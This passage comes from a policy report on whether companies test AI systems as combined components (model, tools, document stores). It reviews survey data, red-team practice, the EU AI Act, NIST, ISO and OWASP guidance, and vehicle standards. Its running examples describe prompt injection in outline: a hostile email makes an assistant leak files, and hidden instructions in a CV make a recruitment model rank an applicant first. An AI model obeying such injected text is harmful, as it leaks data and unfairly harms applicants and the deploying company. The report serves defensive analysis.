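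Such tests are slow. Wang, Xie and colleagues needed more than two hours per car to make three attempts with each of 14 signs. They estimated that 30 attempts would take at least ten hours, and the changing daylight would have made the results hard to compare. A company can test only a few combinations this way, so it needs simulation to choose them and the real car to check whether the simulation was right.

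## How many security teams test AI systems, and what they test

Component tests can miss serious dangers, so it matters whether security teams already test components in combination. Most of the evidence comes from surveys, and security vendors paid for most of those. None of the headline figures measures how many teams test combinations, so they can only narrow down the answer.

### A process for assessing AI tools

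The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) found that the share of organisations with a process for assessing the security of their AI tools before deployment rose from 37% in 2025 to 64% in 2026. In the 2026 survey, 40% reviewed their tools periodically, 24% assessed them once, and roughly a third had no such process. The Forum is a non-profit and does not sell security tests.

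However, an assessment process doesn't have to include a test. A company buying the office assistant might send the vendor a questionnaire, ask where the data will be stored, and approve the purchase. It would count toward the 64% even if nobody had sent the assistant a hostile email. So would a company that assesses the model, the document store and the sending tool one at a time.

Periodic reviews are better than single ones, but their value depends on what prompts them. If a company reviews its assistant every January and connects it to the payments system in March, the new combination goes unreviewed for ten months. The 64% figure is therefore closer to an upper limit on planned testing before deployment than to an estimate of it.

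### What companies count as formal testing

HackerOne (2026) asked more directly about testing. The company sells AI red teaming and runs bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws. In January and February 2026 it surveyed 303 security leaders in six countries, at organisations with revenue of at least $250 million. Of these, 66% said they formally test at least 61% of their AI systems.

HackerOne screened respondents to make sure that they help to track, manage or test AI systems. This excluded organisations where nobody does such work, so the share among all large companies is probably lower. The threshold also doesn't account for which systems are tested. A company that tests seven of its ten AI systems meets it, even if the other three are the agents with the widest permissions.

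HackerOne subtracts the 66% from the 94% of respondents who run more AI systems than a year earlier, and calls the result a 28-point "AI Security Gap". The subtraction makes little sense because a company can both add systems and test most of them. A more useful figure is the 34% of companies that test 60% or less of their systems, which HackerOne's *The Expanding AI Attack Surface* defines as poor coverage.

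Of that group, 89% reported an AI-related attack or vulnerability in the past year, compared with 84% of all respondents. These figures imply a rate of about 81% among companies that test more. The eight-point difference might come from testing or from other differences between the two groups. The measure also includes vulnerabilities, which companies find by testing, so companies that test more may be more likely to report one. IT Brief New Zealand's *HackerOne warns of widening AI security & testing gap* (2026) wrongly gives the 89% as the share of organisations that lack comprehensive testing.

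HackerOne also asked which testing methods the security leaders use. Stephens, in *Some CISOs Feel Prepared for AI, Some Don't*, describes the seven methods on the list. Some of them could cover a combination of components, and some are not tests at all:

| Method | What it involves | Could it test a combination? |
|---|---|---|
| AI red teaming | People attack models, agents or the systems around them. | Yes, if they attack the connected product. |
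| Automated adversarial testing | Software tries many attacks and repeats them after changes. | Yes, if it runs against the connected product. |
| Model security scanning | Software looks for known weaknesses in settings, dependencies and connections. | Rarely, because it looks for faults that somebody has already described. |
| Agent oversight and guardrails | Software limits an agent's permissions and actions. | No. These are controls, which need tests of their own. |
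| Monitoring | Software records prompts, tool calls and outputs in operation. | No, though it may reveal a failure once it happens. |
| External AI-focused testing | Independent specialists examine the system. | It depends on what the contract includes. |
| Bug bounty | Outside researchers look for flaws over a long period. | Yes, if the rules let them attack the connected product. |

A company that relies on scanning, guardrails and monitoring uses three of the seven methods without attacking its own product. Stephens, who founded a security testing consultancy, similarly warns that guardrails do not replace testing. The post's definition of red teaming includes chains of attacks across connected systems, so some of HackerOne's respondents probably test combinations, though the list doesn't show how many.

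### Surveys that ask about attacks

Reported rates of adversarial testing are lower. Kiteworks' *Data Security and Compliance Risk Forecast Report* (2025) found that 24% of respondents' organisations had red-teamed AI. The survey covered 225 security, IT, compliance and risk leaders in late 2025, nearly all at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. Kiteworks does not specialise in testing, but it sells software for controlling how companies exchange private data, so it benefits when customers worry about gaps in their controls.

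Kiteworks' companion brief on education, *Data Security and Compliance Risk*, reported that only 6% of education bodies had red-teamed AI. But just 17 of the survey's 225 respondents worked in education, so the 6% is one person. If education bodies red-teamed AI at the same 24% rate as everyone else, a random group of 17 would still include one or no respondents who had done so about 6% of the time. With ten industries in the survey, one result like this is unsurprising. The headline of THE Journal's *Education's AI Safety Blind Spot* then changed 6% of organisations to 6% of "student-facing systems", although the survey had not counted systems.

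Across the whole sample in Kiteworks' *2026 Data Security Forecast Findings*, 39% of organisations affected by the EU's AI Act had red-teamed AI, compared with 16% of the rest. Rules may lead companies to test, but companies affected by the Act may also be larger or use AI for riskier purposes, and either could explain part of the difference.

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a company's systems. In a December 2025 survey of senior security executives at 300 US companies with at least 3,000 employees, 52% said they included their AI systems among the targets of these tests (Pentera, 2026). The survey asked, "During a penetration test, where do you direct the pentesters to target/test?" The research firm Global Surveyz conducted it for Pentera, which sells automated penetration testing.

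Another question asked which AI-related threats from a list the company's red team or other attack testers cover. Only 4% had not yet added any, so the same respondents' answers suggest a figure of either 52% or 96%, depending on the question. One likely reason for the gap is that the list included phishing messages written by AI, which a company can use to test its employees' caution without owning any AI product. The list also included prompt injection and AI services with excessive permissions, which are much closer to composition-level testing. But a tester can try prompt injection on a model with no connected tools, and can review permissions without running an attack.

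The lowest figure for a whole sample comes from NeuralTrust, which sells security software for AI agents. SecurityInfoWatch's *NeuralTrust Survey Finds CISOs Struggling to Secure AI Agents* reports that 19% of organisations conduct adversarial testing and 16% validate their AI supply chain, the outside parts they build their systems from. NeuralTrust's *The State of AI Agent Security 2026* (2026) reports that 65% monitor what their agents do.

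In surveys by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, "red teaming" can refer to using AI to test other systems. Google commissioned the Alliance's *The State of AI Security and Governance* (2025). SecurityBrief US's *Strong AI governance drives faster secure adoption* (2025) reports that 300 IT and security professionals responded. Google Cloud's summary of the results, *The State of AI Security & Governance* (2025), reports that more than nine in ten security teams are trying out AI, or plan to, for tasks such as spotting threats, red teaming and managing access. This figure covers AI as a tool for attacking and defending other systems, so it is not evidence that security teams attack the AI itself to test it.

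Sponsors can also influence what a survey asks. The agent-security company Zenity paid for another of the association's surveys, which had 445 responses, and helped write the questionnaire, according to Business Wire. The association's own analysts interpreted the answers. A company that sells protection against a problem has little reason to ask who has already solved it, though the sponsor's involvement doesn't make the answers false.

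These percentages would not be comparable even with careful sampling, because the surveys measure different things. HackerOne counts companies that formally test most of their systems, Kiteworks counts those that have red-teamed AI, and Pentera counts those that run penetration tests on it. The differences between 19%, 24%, 52% and 66% are probably due more to question wording and the choice of respondents than to any change over time.

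### How red teamers divide the work

For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who red-team generative AI or work closely with those who do. The interviewees worked at technology companies, specialist contractors, universities and government projects, and more than half had less than a year of experience.

Some teams had very narrow tasks. One worked on a social media product that writes comments under users' posts. Its four members each covered a different set of keywords and discussed only those. Another team received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the system would repeat them. Such tests can show that the model writes a forbidden word, but they don't cover what other components do with the model's output.

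At a fashion company, the team divided its simulated attacks by area, with colleagues attacking different parts of the app. This sensibly avoids duplicate work, but it can leave interactions between the parts untested. For example, if one tester takes the office assistant's email reader and another takes its document store, both can finish without testing whether an email can change which document the assistant opens, unless a manager assigns that test to someone.

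Starting late further limits what teams test. Eleven interviewees said that red teaming began only after developers had built the software, and four mentioned tests just before release. By then, fixing a flaw in how the parts connect can be expensive because it may require a redesign. One contractor's team broke into the systems behind a weather-prediction product and found that it could pause the sensors. The defending team could not repair the flaw, which lay in the architecture, and managers ordered the testers to stop. Another contractor recalled a manager hinting, on the fifth day of a test, that it would be better to let the defenders win.

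One manager told testers to skip attacks already documented online, because engineers would have fixed those. This is poor advice for a product whose parts keep changing, because an old attack may work again after a supplier replaces the model.

Ren and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in one country, which cannot show how common these practices are and were not meant to. They also excluded two people who tested AI in textile manufacturing, because the study was about harm to users from generated content, so the interviews provide little evidence about factories or cars. They do give a believable account of how a company can employ red teamers, truthfully report that it tests its AI, and still not test the connections between components.

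### Which version the testers receive

The companies that develop large models face a related choice about what to give outside testers. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, distinguish a model from a system in much the same way as the Singapore Consensus does, and describe four kinds of access:

- **An early model without safeguards.** Testers can learn what the model is capable of, but it behaves differently from the version that customers will get.
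- **A model with some safeguards.** Testers can check, for example, whether it refuses harmful requests.
- **A model with safeguards in both the model and the surrounding system.** This is closer to the product, but it may lack the monitoring and enforcement that OpenAI uses in operation.
- **The released product.** Testers meet all the safeguards in use, along with any connected tools that the exercise covers.

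A test can fully match what users have only once the product is released. Testing earlier gives developers more time to make changes but leaves out more of the system's components. Ahmad and colleagues present this as a trade-off and suggest choosing which version to test based on the test's purpose. That is reasonable, but it means a statement such as "outside experts red-teamed the model before release" may describe a test with no tools attached.

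OpenAI's list of possible test areas includes tools such as web browsing, running code and links to other systems, where these add to what the model can do in ways that might pose risks. Its examples include purchases and financial transactions. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that testers will need better ways to record their findings as models call on other systems. A saved prompt and reply are enough to reproduce a rude answer, but to reproduce a leak, a developer also needs to know which tools were connected, what permissions they had and what each returned.

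The paper dates from November 2024 and may not match OpenAI's current practice. Its four kinds of access still help readers interpret a system card, the document in which a developer reports how it tested a new model. Readers can learn about combined components from a card only if it specifies which version the testers used and which tools they could reach.

Even thorough testing of a developer's own product doesn't cover the systems customers build with it. OpenAI can test its model with its own browser, but not with a particular company's contract archive and mail permissions. The customer is the first to combine these parts, and its security team may reasonably believe that the developer has already done the red teaming.

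### Why combinations fall between teams

At a typical company, the office assistant would have several owners. The IT department runs the email reader, another department manages the document store, an outside supplier provides the model, and a software team wrote the sending tool. Each can test its own part and pass the result on, but none is specifically responsible for testing whether a stranger's email can get a confidential file sent outside the company.

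Surveys suggest that this arrangement is common. Pentera found that 56% of companies share responsibility for AI security among several teams, while 20% give it to the security team alone. Kiteworks' *2026 Data Security and Compliance Risk Report* (2026), a later survey of 459 professionals, found that only 24% had a dedicated team for governing how AI uses data. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 228 professionals in which responsibility for agents' access was similarly fragmented. People from several departments may understand the connections better than a single team would, but somebody still has to bring them together and decide which paths to test. Majumdar and colleagues complain that red teams concentrate on the model, a problem that would be easier to fix if one person were responsible for the whole product.

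Testing is also harder when suppliers disclose little. In Kiteworks' first survey, only 36% of organisations could see how their partners handle data in AI systems. A customer that does not know which filters surround a supplier's model, or which other services the model calls, will struggle to choose good tests. It can still test the whole product from the outside, so poor disclosure makes composition-level testing less efficient but is not a complete excuse for omitting it.

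Some companies do not know what they have connected. None of the 300 executives in Pentera's survey claimed full visibility of the AI systems in use, and 66% described their visibility as limited. A survey announced by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) found unknown AI agents at 82% of enterprises. According to The Paypers, Token Security commissioned that survey, which had 418 respondents. Kiteworks found that 72% of organisations could not produce a reliable inventory of their software components. Its later survey found that 44% left AI systems out of their data inventories. If a sales team connects its own agent to the document store without telling the security team, the security team will not know to test that path.

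Changes to a system's components can also make test results out of date. In the later Kiteworks survey, 74% of organisations could not log which version of a model had produced a given output, so they might not notice when a supplier's update has this effect. Google Cloud reports that companies use an average of 2.6 models, each of which may change on its own schedule. Ahmad and colleagues warn that their own red-teaming findings can become outdated as a product develops.

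Kiteworks reports that 23% of organisations with AI in production have never tested whether they can stop an agent. The same summary gives the share with a working switch for stopping agents as 30% in one place and 21% in another. If so few have a switch, it is hard to see how most of the organisations outside the 23% could have tested one. It is plausible that many organisations lack a tested way to stop an agent, but the exact percentages deserve little trust.

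A lack of money seems to be a smaller obstacle than a lack of knowledge. When Pentera asked executives for the two biggest barriers to securing AI, 50% chose a lack of expertise, 48% a lack of visibility, 30% unclear testing methods and 17% a limited budget. A list of connections and an agreed way to test them might therefore help these companies more than extra funding. The companies surveyed are large and have substantial security budgets, so small firms might answer differently.

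### What the data allow, and a better question

Most large organisations now have some process for assessing AI tools, and between a fifth and a half appear to run adversarial tests on their AI systems. The share that deliberately tests combinations of components is unknown, but it is probably below half, because this also requires a team to know which components are connected and to test the product with its tools attached.

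The surveys could also miss some of this work, because a penetration tester who examines an ordinary business application may follow data from a web form through a language model to a database without calling it AI red teaming. Defenders of existing system tests can point to this possibility, but neither they nor supporters of a separate duty can show whether it is common or rare.

A survey could settle much of the disagreement by asking about one product and one kind of test:

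> This question is about the AI product your organisation most recently put into use that can act through other software, for example by sending messages or changing records. Since any of its parts last changed, has anyone tested, with the same tools and permissions as in normal use, whether an error or hostile input entering through one part could cause harm through another?

The answers would be "yes", "yes, but only before the last change", "no, we tested the parts separately", "no, we tested the whole product only in ordinary use", "no, we have not tested it" and "don't know". Asking about the most recent product prevents respondents from choosing the one they tested best. Mentioning errors extends the question to failures without an attacker, such as an agent relying on out-of-date laboratory results. "Don't know" would also be informative, because many companies have agents that their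 security teams have never seen.

The survey should require anyone who answers "yes" to name one path the team tested and the date of the test. An answer such as "we asked the model for harmful instructions" would put the company in a different category. With a random sample of 400 organisations, the margin of error would be at most about five percentage points. Several of the vendors' surveys had between 300 and 459 respondents, so a survey of this size should be affordable, although a random sample is harder to obtain than a panel of volunteers.

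## What general AI standards and laws require

A separate duty to test how AI components interact would be redundant if existing rules already required companies to do such testing. Supporters of the duty assume that the rules do not. Four questions help check this assumption against the texts: whether the thing under test is a component or the whole system, whether the text names tests of interactions, whether any test must be adversarial, and whether changing a part triggers a retest.

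### What the AI Act makes companies test

The EU's AI Act is a binding law that covers many sectors, but its main testing duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications. Annex I lists product laws, such as the one on medical devices, and AI used as a safety component in those products can also count as high-risk. Vehicles mostly follow their own approval rules. The office assistant that answers suppliers' questions falls under neither annex, so these duties don't require anyone to check whether it leaks files.

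That would change if the company used the assistant to rank job applicants. A document reader might extract the text of each CV, the model might rank the applicants, and the sending tool might invite the best ones to an interview. The company would then become the assistant's "provider", the party responsible for testing it, because it had given the assistant a high-risk purpose.

In the European Commission's consolidated text, Article 9 requires the provider to test the system before selling it or putting it into use, and earlier in development where appropriate. Because this duty applies to the whole system, separate reports on the reader, the model and the sending tool would not be enough. The provider chooses metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" in advance, and these must suit the system's purpose.

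A system can meet such a threshold even if one interaction fails every time. Suppose the company requires the assistant to agree with human recruiters on 98% of 10,000 test applications, and it agrees on 98.5%. Now suppose 20 applicants whom it had ranked as the recruiters did add hidden instructions to rank them first, and the attack works every time. Agreement falls to 98.3%, and the product still passes. The company could instead set a separate limit for attacks, such as a success rate below 1%. To show this with 95% confidence, it would need 299 attempts with no successes. Article 9 doesn't specify which of these tests to run.

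It also doesn't mention attacks, but paragraph 6 requires testing to ensure compliance with the other requirements for high-risk systems. One of these, Article 15(5), requires a system to resist outsiders who try to change its behavior by exploiting its weaknesses. It is hard to see how a provider could show this without attacking the system, so the Act implies an adversarial test of the whole product. A provider might still argue that a design review and the model supplier's own tests are enough, and the text doesn't clearly rule this out.

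Article 15 also lists attacks specific to AI, mainly those on models and their training, such as poisoned training data and inputs that make a model err. If an attack passes from a CV through the model to the sending tool, the list covers the input, but only the article's general wording on resistance to outsiders covers the harm further along the path.

Article 55 of the Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk to conduct and document adversarial tests of the model. This is the Act's clearest requirement for attack testing, but it covers only one component of a system. The Act also requires testing of the whole system, but there attack testing is only implied.

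### Where the Act mentions interactions

Under Article 9(4), providers must consider the "possible interaction" between the Act's requirements, for example when a measure that improves security makes human oversight harder. The provision does not require them to examine whether combined components, such as a document reader and a model, are safe together.

Paragraph 4 of Article 15 is more useful because it requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings, especially those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. Article 3 also includes interaction with other systems in its definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse, and Article 9 requires providers to evaluate the risks of such misuse. A lawyer could reasonably read these provisions together as requiring providers to examine interactions before sale.

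However, the provisions that name interaction mainly cover connections between the system and something outside it. The path from a CV to an invitation is internal if one company sells the reader, model and sending tool as a single system, but partly external if the customer supplies the sending tool. Different wording could therefore apply to the same failure depending on who supplied the parts, and none of it specifies how many paths to test.

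The documentation rules come closer to composition-level testing. Annex IV requires a technical file that explains how the software components feed into one another, how the provider used or modified other companies' tools, and which outside hardware and software the system can interact with. The file must also include software versions and signed test reports. A properly completed file will contain much of what a tester needs to know about the system's connections, but Annex IV doesn't require a test of each one. A separate duty would involve a list of tested interactions, which could fill much of this gap.

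Article 72 explicitly requires providers to monitor their systems after sale and, where relevant, analyse how those systems interact with other AI systems. Recital 155, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, extends this analysis to other devices and software. This monitoring could reveal that a customer's calendar program is feeding wrong dates to the recruitment assistant. But it starts only after people have begun to rely on the product, so it is too late to count as proactive testing.

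### When a new part requires a new assessment

Article 43 of the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change after sale that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. Recital 128 gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. The recital doesn't specify whether replacing one language model with another counts.

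The definition can make it hard for a provider that changes a part to know whether the product needs a new assessment. Suppose the model's supplier issues a new version that ranks ordinary applicants just as well but more often follows instructions hidden in CVs. This makes the product less resistant to attack and so could affect its compliance, but the provider won't know that unless it repeats the attack tests. Without that knowledge, it has no obvious reason to order the assessment that would require those tests. The recital sets a lower bar because it covers changes that "may affect" compliance, but recitals guide the interpretation of a law and don't create duties of their own.

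A provider can also avoid a new assessment by planning changes in advance. For example, it could state in its first assessment that it expects to update the model every six months. This is sensible if the provider has tested how it will handle an update. Annex IV calls for a detailed description of planned changes, the measures that will keep the system compliant, and the related test reports. It would be a loophole if authorities accepted a vague promise to use "the latest version". *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, discusses the boundary between ordinary changes and substantial modifications.

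Even without a new conformity assessment, the provider must keep the system's performance consistent throughout its life (Article 15) and regularly review its risks (Article 9). A careful provider would therefore retest the connections around a new model, but the Act doesn't state plainly that changing a component invalidates earlier tests of its interactions.

### Getting access to other companies' parts

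A provider that wants to test a combination often needs help from the companies that made the parts. Article 25(4) of the Act requires the provider and its suppliers of models, tools and other components to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. It exempts suppliers that publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence, unless they supply general-purpose models.

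CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) points out that real supply chains are often far more complex and dynamic than the roles set out in the Act. A provider may have an agreement with the company that sells it a document reader, but that company may rely on a text-recognition service the provider has never heard of.

The *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a package of amendments that the European Parliament and Council (2026) adopted in July 2026, strengthened the article. When a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must tell it about known limitations and failure modes and give it targeted access for testing. Breaking this duty, or the duty to make a written agreement, can now lead to a fine. The disclosure requirement is probably the most useful change in the package for composition-level testing, because testers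 can use a known weakness in one part to decide which connections to attack first.

However, the original provider does not have to cooperate in this way if it clearly stated that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. The maker of the office assistant could say this in its terms of use, and a company that then used the assistant for recruitment would have to test a product whose inner workings it can't see. The separate duty to make a written agreement with suppliers has no such exception, but it is unclear from the text whether the company could rely on that duty instead.

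### Who checks, and from when

Article 43 lets providers assess their own systems in seven of the eight areas covered by Annex III. In the eighth, biometrics, a provider can avoid an outside assessor only if it has fully applied official European standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Recruitment is one of the seven, so the maker of the recruitment assistant would decide for itself whether it had tested enough interactions, with no outside check unless an authority later asked to see its file.

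Outside assessors must qualify for particular types of AI. The Omnibus introduces a list of codes for these types, including one for systems that process text, one for images and video, and a catch-all code for emerging technologies, including agents. An assessor can hold several codes, but none covers the ability to judge how different technologies behave when combined.

The duties for high-risk systems also don't apply yet. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The start date for AI in Annex I products is now 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council attributed the delay to late standards and slow preparation by national authorities.

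Systems that reach the market before these dates are exempt from the rules unless their design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If the recruitment assistant first goes on sale in November 2027, its maker can keep selling the same design in 2029 without ever carrying out the tests in Article 9. The exemption gives the maker a reason to describe a replacement model as a minor change so that it can avoid those tests.

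CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are writing the standards that will turn Articles 9 and 15 into detailed procedures. Their first draft for the Act to go out for public comment, in October 2025, covered quality management. A provider that follows an official standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement, so these standards may influence testing more than the Act itself. If the standards require providers to trace each connection to a test, much of the argument for a separate duty in Europe would disappear.

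The Omnibus also confirms that a high-risk system counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it meets the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. That law requires manufacturers to test product security regularly and to take care when they build in other companies' components. This is close to the view that AI belongs within established security testing, but it doesn't settle whether a manufacturer's regular tests will include a CV with hidden instructions.

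### What the voluntary standards add

Apart from the EU's laws, companies mostly choose which documents to follow. Of these, *ISO/IEC 42001* (2023), an international standard for managing AI, least resembles a product test. Certification covers an organisation's management system, including how it assesses risks and assigns responsibility. The organisation must reassess risks when significant changes occur, but it decides for itself what to test. The certificate is therefore not evidence that anyone has tested a particular product by attacking it.

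ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 (2025) is a technical specification for testing AI. According to its public abstract, it gives requirements and guidance for applying ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, an older series on software testing, to "AI systems and their components". Teams choose their tests according to risk. The older series includes pairwise testing and other established methods for covering combinations, which a team can use if it recognises an interaction as a risk. The abstract doesn't mention interactions or attacks as subjects that must be tested.

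The NIST AI Risk Management Framework (2023) recommends that organisations map the risks of all components, including those from other companies, and evaluate the security of the whole system. Its 2024 companion for generative AI lists "value chain and component integration" as one of twelve risks and suggests red teaming against threats such as prompt injection. Both documents direct teams that choose to follow them to the risks of combining components, but neither sets a minimum number of interactions to test or specifies which system changes make earlier test results out of date.

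The European telecommunications standards body ETSI has a more definite rule about changes in EN 304 223, a baseline for AI security that grew out of a British code of practice. The standard calls for security testing of models, applications and systems before release. It treats a major system update as a new version of a model, so the update needs new security tests. This is the clearest retesting rule in any of the general standards, but someone still has to decide which updates are major. Connecting the recruitment assistant to a payroll database might take one line of configuration, so a team could easily regard it as minor.

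OWASP, a non-profit community for software security, comes closest to describing composition-level testing. Its *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) covers the model, the surrounding application, the infrastructure and behaviour in operation. Its *AI Testing Guide* (2025) divides tests among the application, model, infrastructure and data. The *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (December 2025) lists insecure communication between agents and cascading failures among the main risks, both of which arise from connections between components. The three guides show that security specialists know about the problem, but companies are not required to follow the guidance.

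### NIST's unfinished documents

The US standards institute has three further projects that bear on combinations, and none of them had produced a final text by autumn 2026.

NIST's outline, *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), explains more clearly than most official documents why AI is difficult to test in stages. Models behave unpredictably, which makes it hard to work out how they will affect the software built on top of them. Parts may also influence each other in many directions, rather than forming separate layers that can be tested one at a time. As a result, unit and integration tests are often hard to apply or need adapting.

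The outline also warns against limiting a security evaluation to the model, because the findings would leave out areas such as infrastructure. This warning strongly supports the premises behind a separate duty. But NIST proposes a general framework with no required methods, because it thinks the field is changing too quickly to set them.

NIST's outline reserves "testing" for a strictly specified, repeatable procedure that measures defined characteristics, and treats it as one form of evaluation. An open-ended search by people for unexpected routes through a product would probably count as evaluation but not as testing. A contract that required only "testing" in this sense could therefore leave out the work most likely to find an unknown interaction.

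On 30 July 2026, NIST still listed this project as an outline. A finished standard is probably some way off, because NIST plans to gather more public comment before submitting a full draft to the US committee that takes part in international AI standards work. That committee could then propose the draft for adoption. NIST also considered a pilot project on reference designs showing the components of AI systems and how they relate, but did not choose it. Such designs would have helped testers agree on which connections to examine.

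The second project, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), is more practical. This draft, open for comment until 6 October, describes a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own goals. The name combines "decathlon" with the abbreviation for test, evaluation, verification and validation, because the assessment puts a system through a series of events and uses tools to collect data on the qualities of interest. For example, a company could make one event a hostile CV reaching the ranking model, and record which tools the model then calls. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) explains that organisations build their own evaluations under this framework instead of using a uniform test. A company that never thinks of hostile CVs can therefore follow the method and miss them.

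The third project would apply NIST's general catalogue of security controls to AI through "overlays" that select and adapt controls for particular uses. Two of the five proposed overlays cover single agents and systems of several agents. In October 2026, NIST renamed the series *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, after an executive order told US agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". After the renaming, the project page still listed both agent overlays as proposals. The documents available there included a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI.

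NIST had aimed to publish the first full draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which ended in September. Despite the delay, an agency could test an agent today using the existing catalogue of controls, which includes penetration testing, red-team exercises, and developer tests at the unit, integration, system and regression levels. The agency would still have to decide how deeply to test and which connections are important, and guidance for systems of several agents would help most with those decisions.

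### The answers side by side

| Document | Status in late 2026 | What is under test? | Does it name interactions? | Must a test be adversarial? | Does changing a part trigger a retest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk duties | Binding law, but duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Whole system | Yes, in the rules on resilience, documentation and monitoring, but not as a required test | Implied | A new assessment, but only after a "substantial modification" |
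| AI Act, Article 55 | Binding law | General-purpose model | No | Yes | No specific trigger |
| NIST risk framework and generative AI profile | Voluntary | System and components | Yes, as a risk | Suggested | No specific trigger |
| NIST outline for a testing standard | Draft outline | System and components | Yes, as a difficulty | No | Repeated evaluation where the goals require it |
| TEVV-Athlon | Draft, voluntary | AI system | The user decides | The user decides | The user decides |
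| NIST agent overlays | Proposed | Single agents and groups of agents | No control text yet | No control text yet | No control text yet |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, with certification | The organisation's management of AI | No | No | A new risk assessment after significant changes |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 (public abstract) | Voluntary | System and components | No | No | No |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary | Models, applications and systems | Not as a separate test | Security tests required, method open | Yes, after major updates |
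| OWASP guides | Voluntary | Models, applications and agents | Yes | Yes, for red teaming | No binding trigger |

Several texts mention interactions, and the AI Act makes providers test the whole system, so it is too strong to say that general standards ignore combinations. But none of the binding texts in the table explicitly requires a company to test the interactions between its product's components under attack before sale and to repeat those tests when a component changes. Each of these elements appears in at least one text, though the more specific the wording, the less likely it is to be compulsory.

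The AI Act obliges providers to deal with known and reasonably foreseeable risks. Defenders of existing system tests can fairly argue that this general duty already covers dangerous interactions between components, since a provider that knew of one and left it untested could hardly claim to have managed its risks. The argument is less convincing for unknown interactions, because a provider that never examined how its components interact can say, perhaps sincerely, that it didn't foresee the failure.

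### What a study of gaps can add

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities (2025)* tried to quantify gaps in three frameworks: NIST's risk framework, the UK data protection regulator's AI risk toolkit, and ALTAI, an EU checklist for trustworthy AI. Five researchers read them line by line and recorded a concern wherever a recommendation, if followed as written, could weaken security. Four industry experts then checked the findings, and the final list had 136 concerns.

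The team rated each concern from 1 to 5 for probability and from 1 to 4 for severity, and used these ratings to calculate risk scores. It then worked out how much of the total came from each type of cause. In ALTAI, for example, processes without enough detail had an average score of 0.33, or about a third of the total risk. NIST's framework did not address 69.23% of the identified risks.

The 69% is a share of the risks the auditors identified, so it doesn't mean that the framework misses 69% of all threats to AI. Agreement among the readers was high, at 0.84 to 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but agreement that a sentence is vague doesn't show that the vagueness leads to breaches. Two decimal places also suggest more precision than such ratings can support. The study acknowledges that the British and EU documents were designed to protect rights or promote trustworthy AI, and that companies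 later used them as security guides.

The audit is weak evidence about composition-level testing because it ended in May 2024, covered neither the AI Act nor the ISO standards, and didn't examine whether each framework requires tests of interactions. Its most relevant finding is that security controls were particularly hard to enforce for components from other companies. This supports the general complaint that AI frameworks are vague, and it fits the supplier problem that Article 25 is meant to solve.

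### Would fixed methods go out of date?

The best argument against writing such tests into a standard is that they would soon be obsolete. If a 2023 rule had required companies to try a particular list of jailbreaks, developers would have trained their models to refuse those prompts, and by 2026 a perfect score would have been little evidence that a model could resist new attacks. Companies would still have had to test against the list, perhaps in place of running better tests. NIST makes a version of this argument in its outline, and industry groups have told NIST much the same.

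The argument is persuasive about methods but much less so about coverage, because a rule could specify which paths need a test and let companies choose the attacks. For the recruitment assistant, the path from a CV to an interview invitation would need a test whether the testers used a prompt from 2023 or an automated attacker from 2026, and it would still need one after new models made some attacks useless.

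If a rule requires testing but doesn't specify methods, a company could try one weak attack on each path and declare the work complete. Under NIST's outline, evaluators would report what they could and could not measure, how uncertain the results are, and why they prioritised one objective over another, which would partly address this problem. If these reports also listed the paths tested, the number and type of attempts, and the component versions, a customer or regulator could recognise a token test without having to prescribe test methods.

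## What vehicle safety and security rules require

A car might run a stop sign because a camera wire has come loose, fog hides the sign, the detector was trained on too few pictures of wet signs, or someone has attacked the system. Carmakers have a separate standard for each cause: ISO 26262 for faults, ISO 21448 for situations that a fault-free design can't handle, ISO/PAS 8800 for AI, and ISO/SAE 21434 for attacks. Following them is voluntary, although customers and approval authorities often expect it. The binding rules are national and EU laws and the regulations that countries agree at a UN forum in Geneva.

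### Faults

ISO 26262 covers faults in a vehicle's electronics and software. Engineers consider what each function could do wrong and rate every hazardous event for severity, exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the event could cause harm) and controllability (a higher rating means that drivers find the harm harder to avoid). *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the table that converts these ratings into a safety level. If no rating is zero, the level depends only on their sum. A total of 7 gives level A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D, the strictest. A total of 6 or less gives QM (quality management), which means that the company's normal quality procedures are enough.

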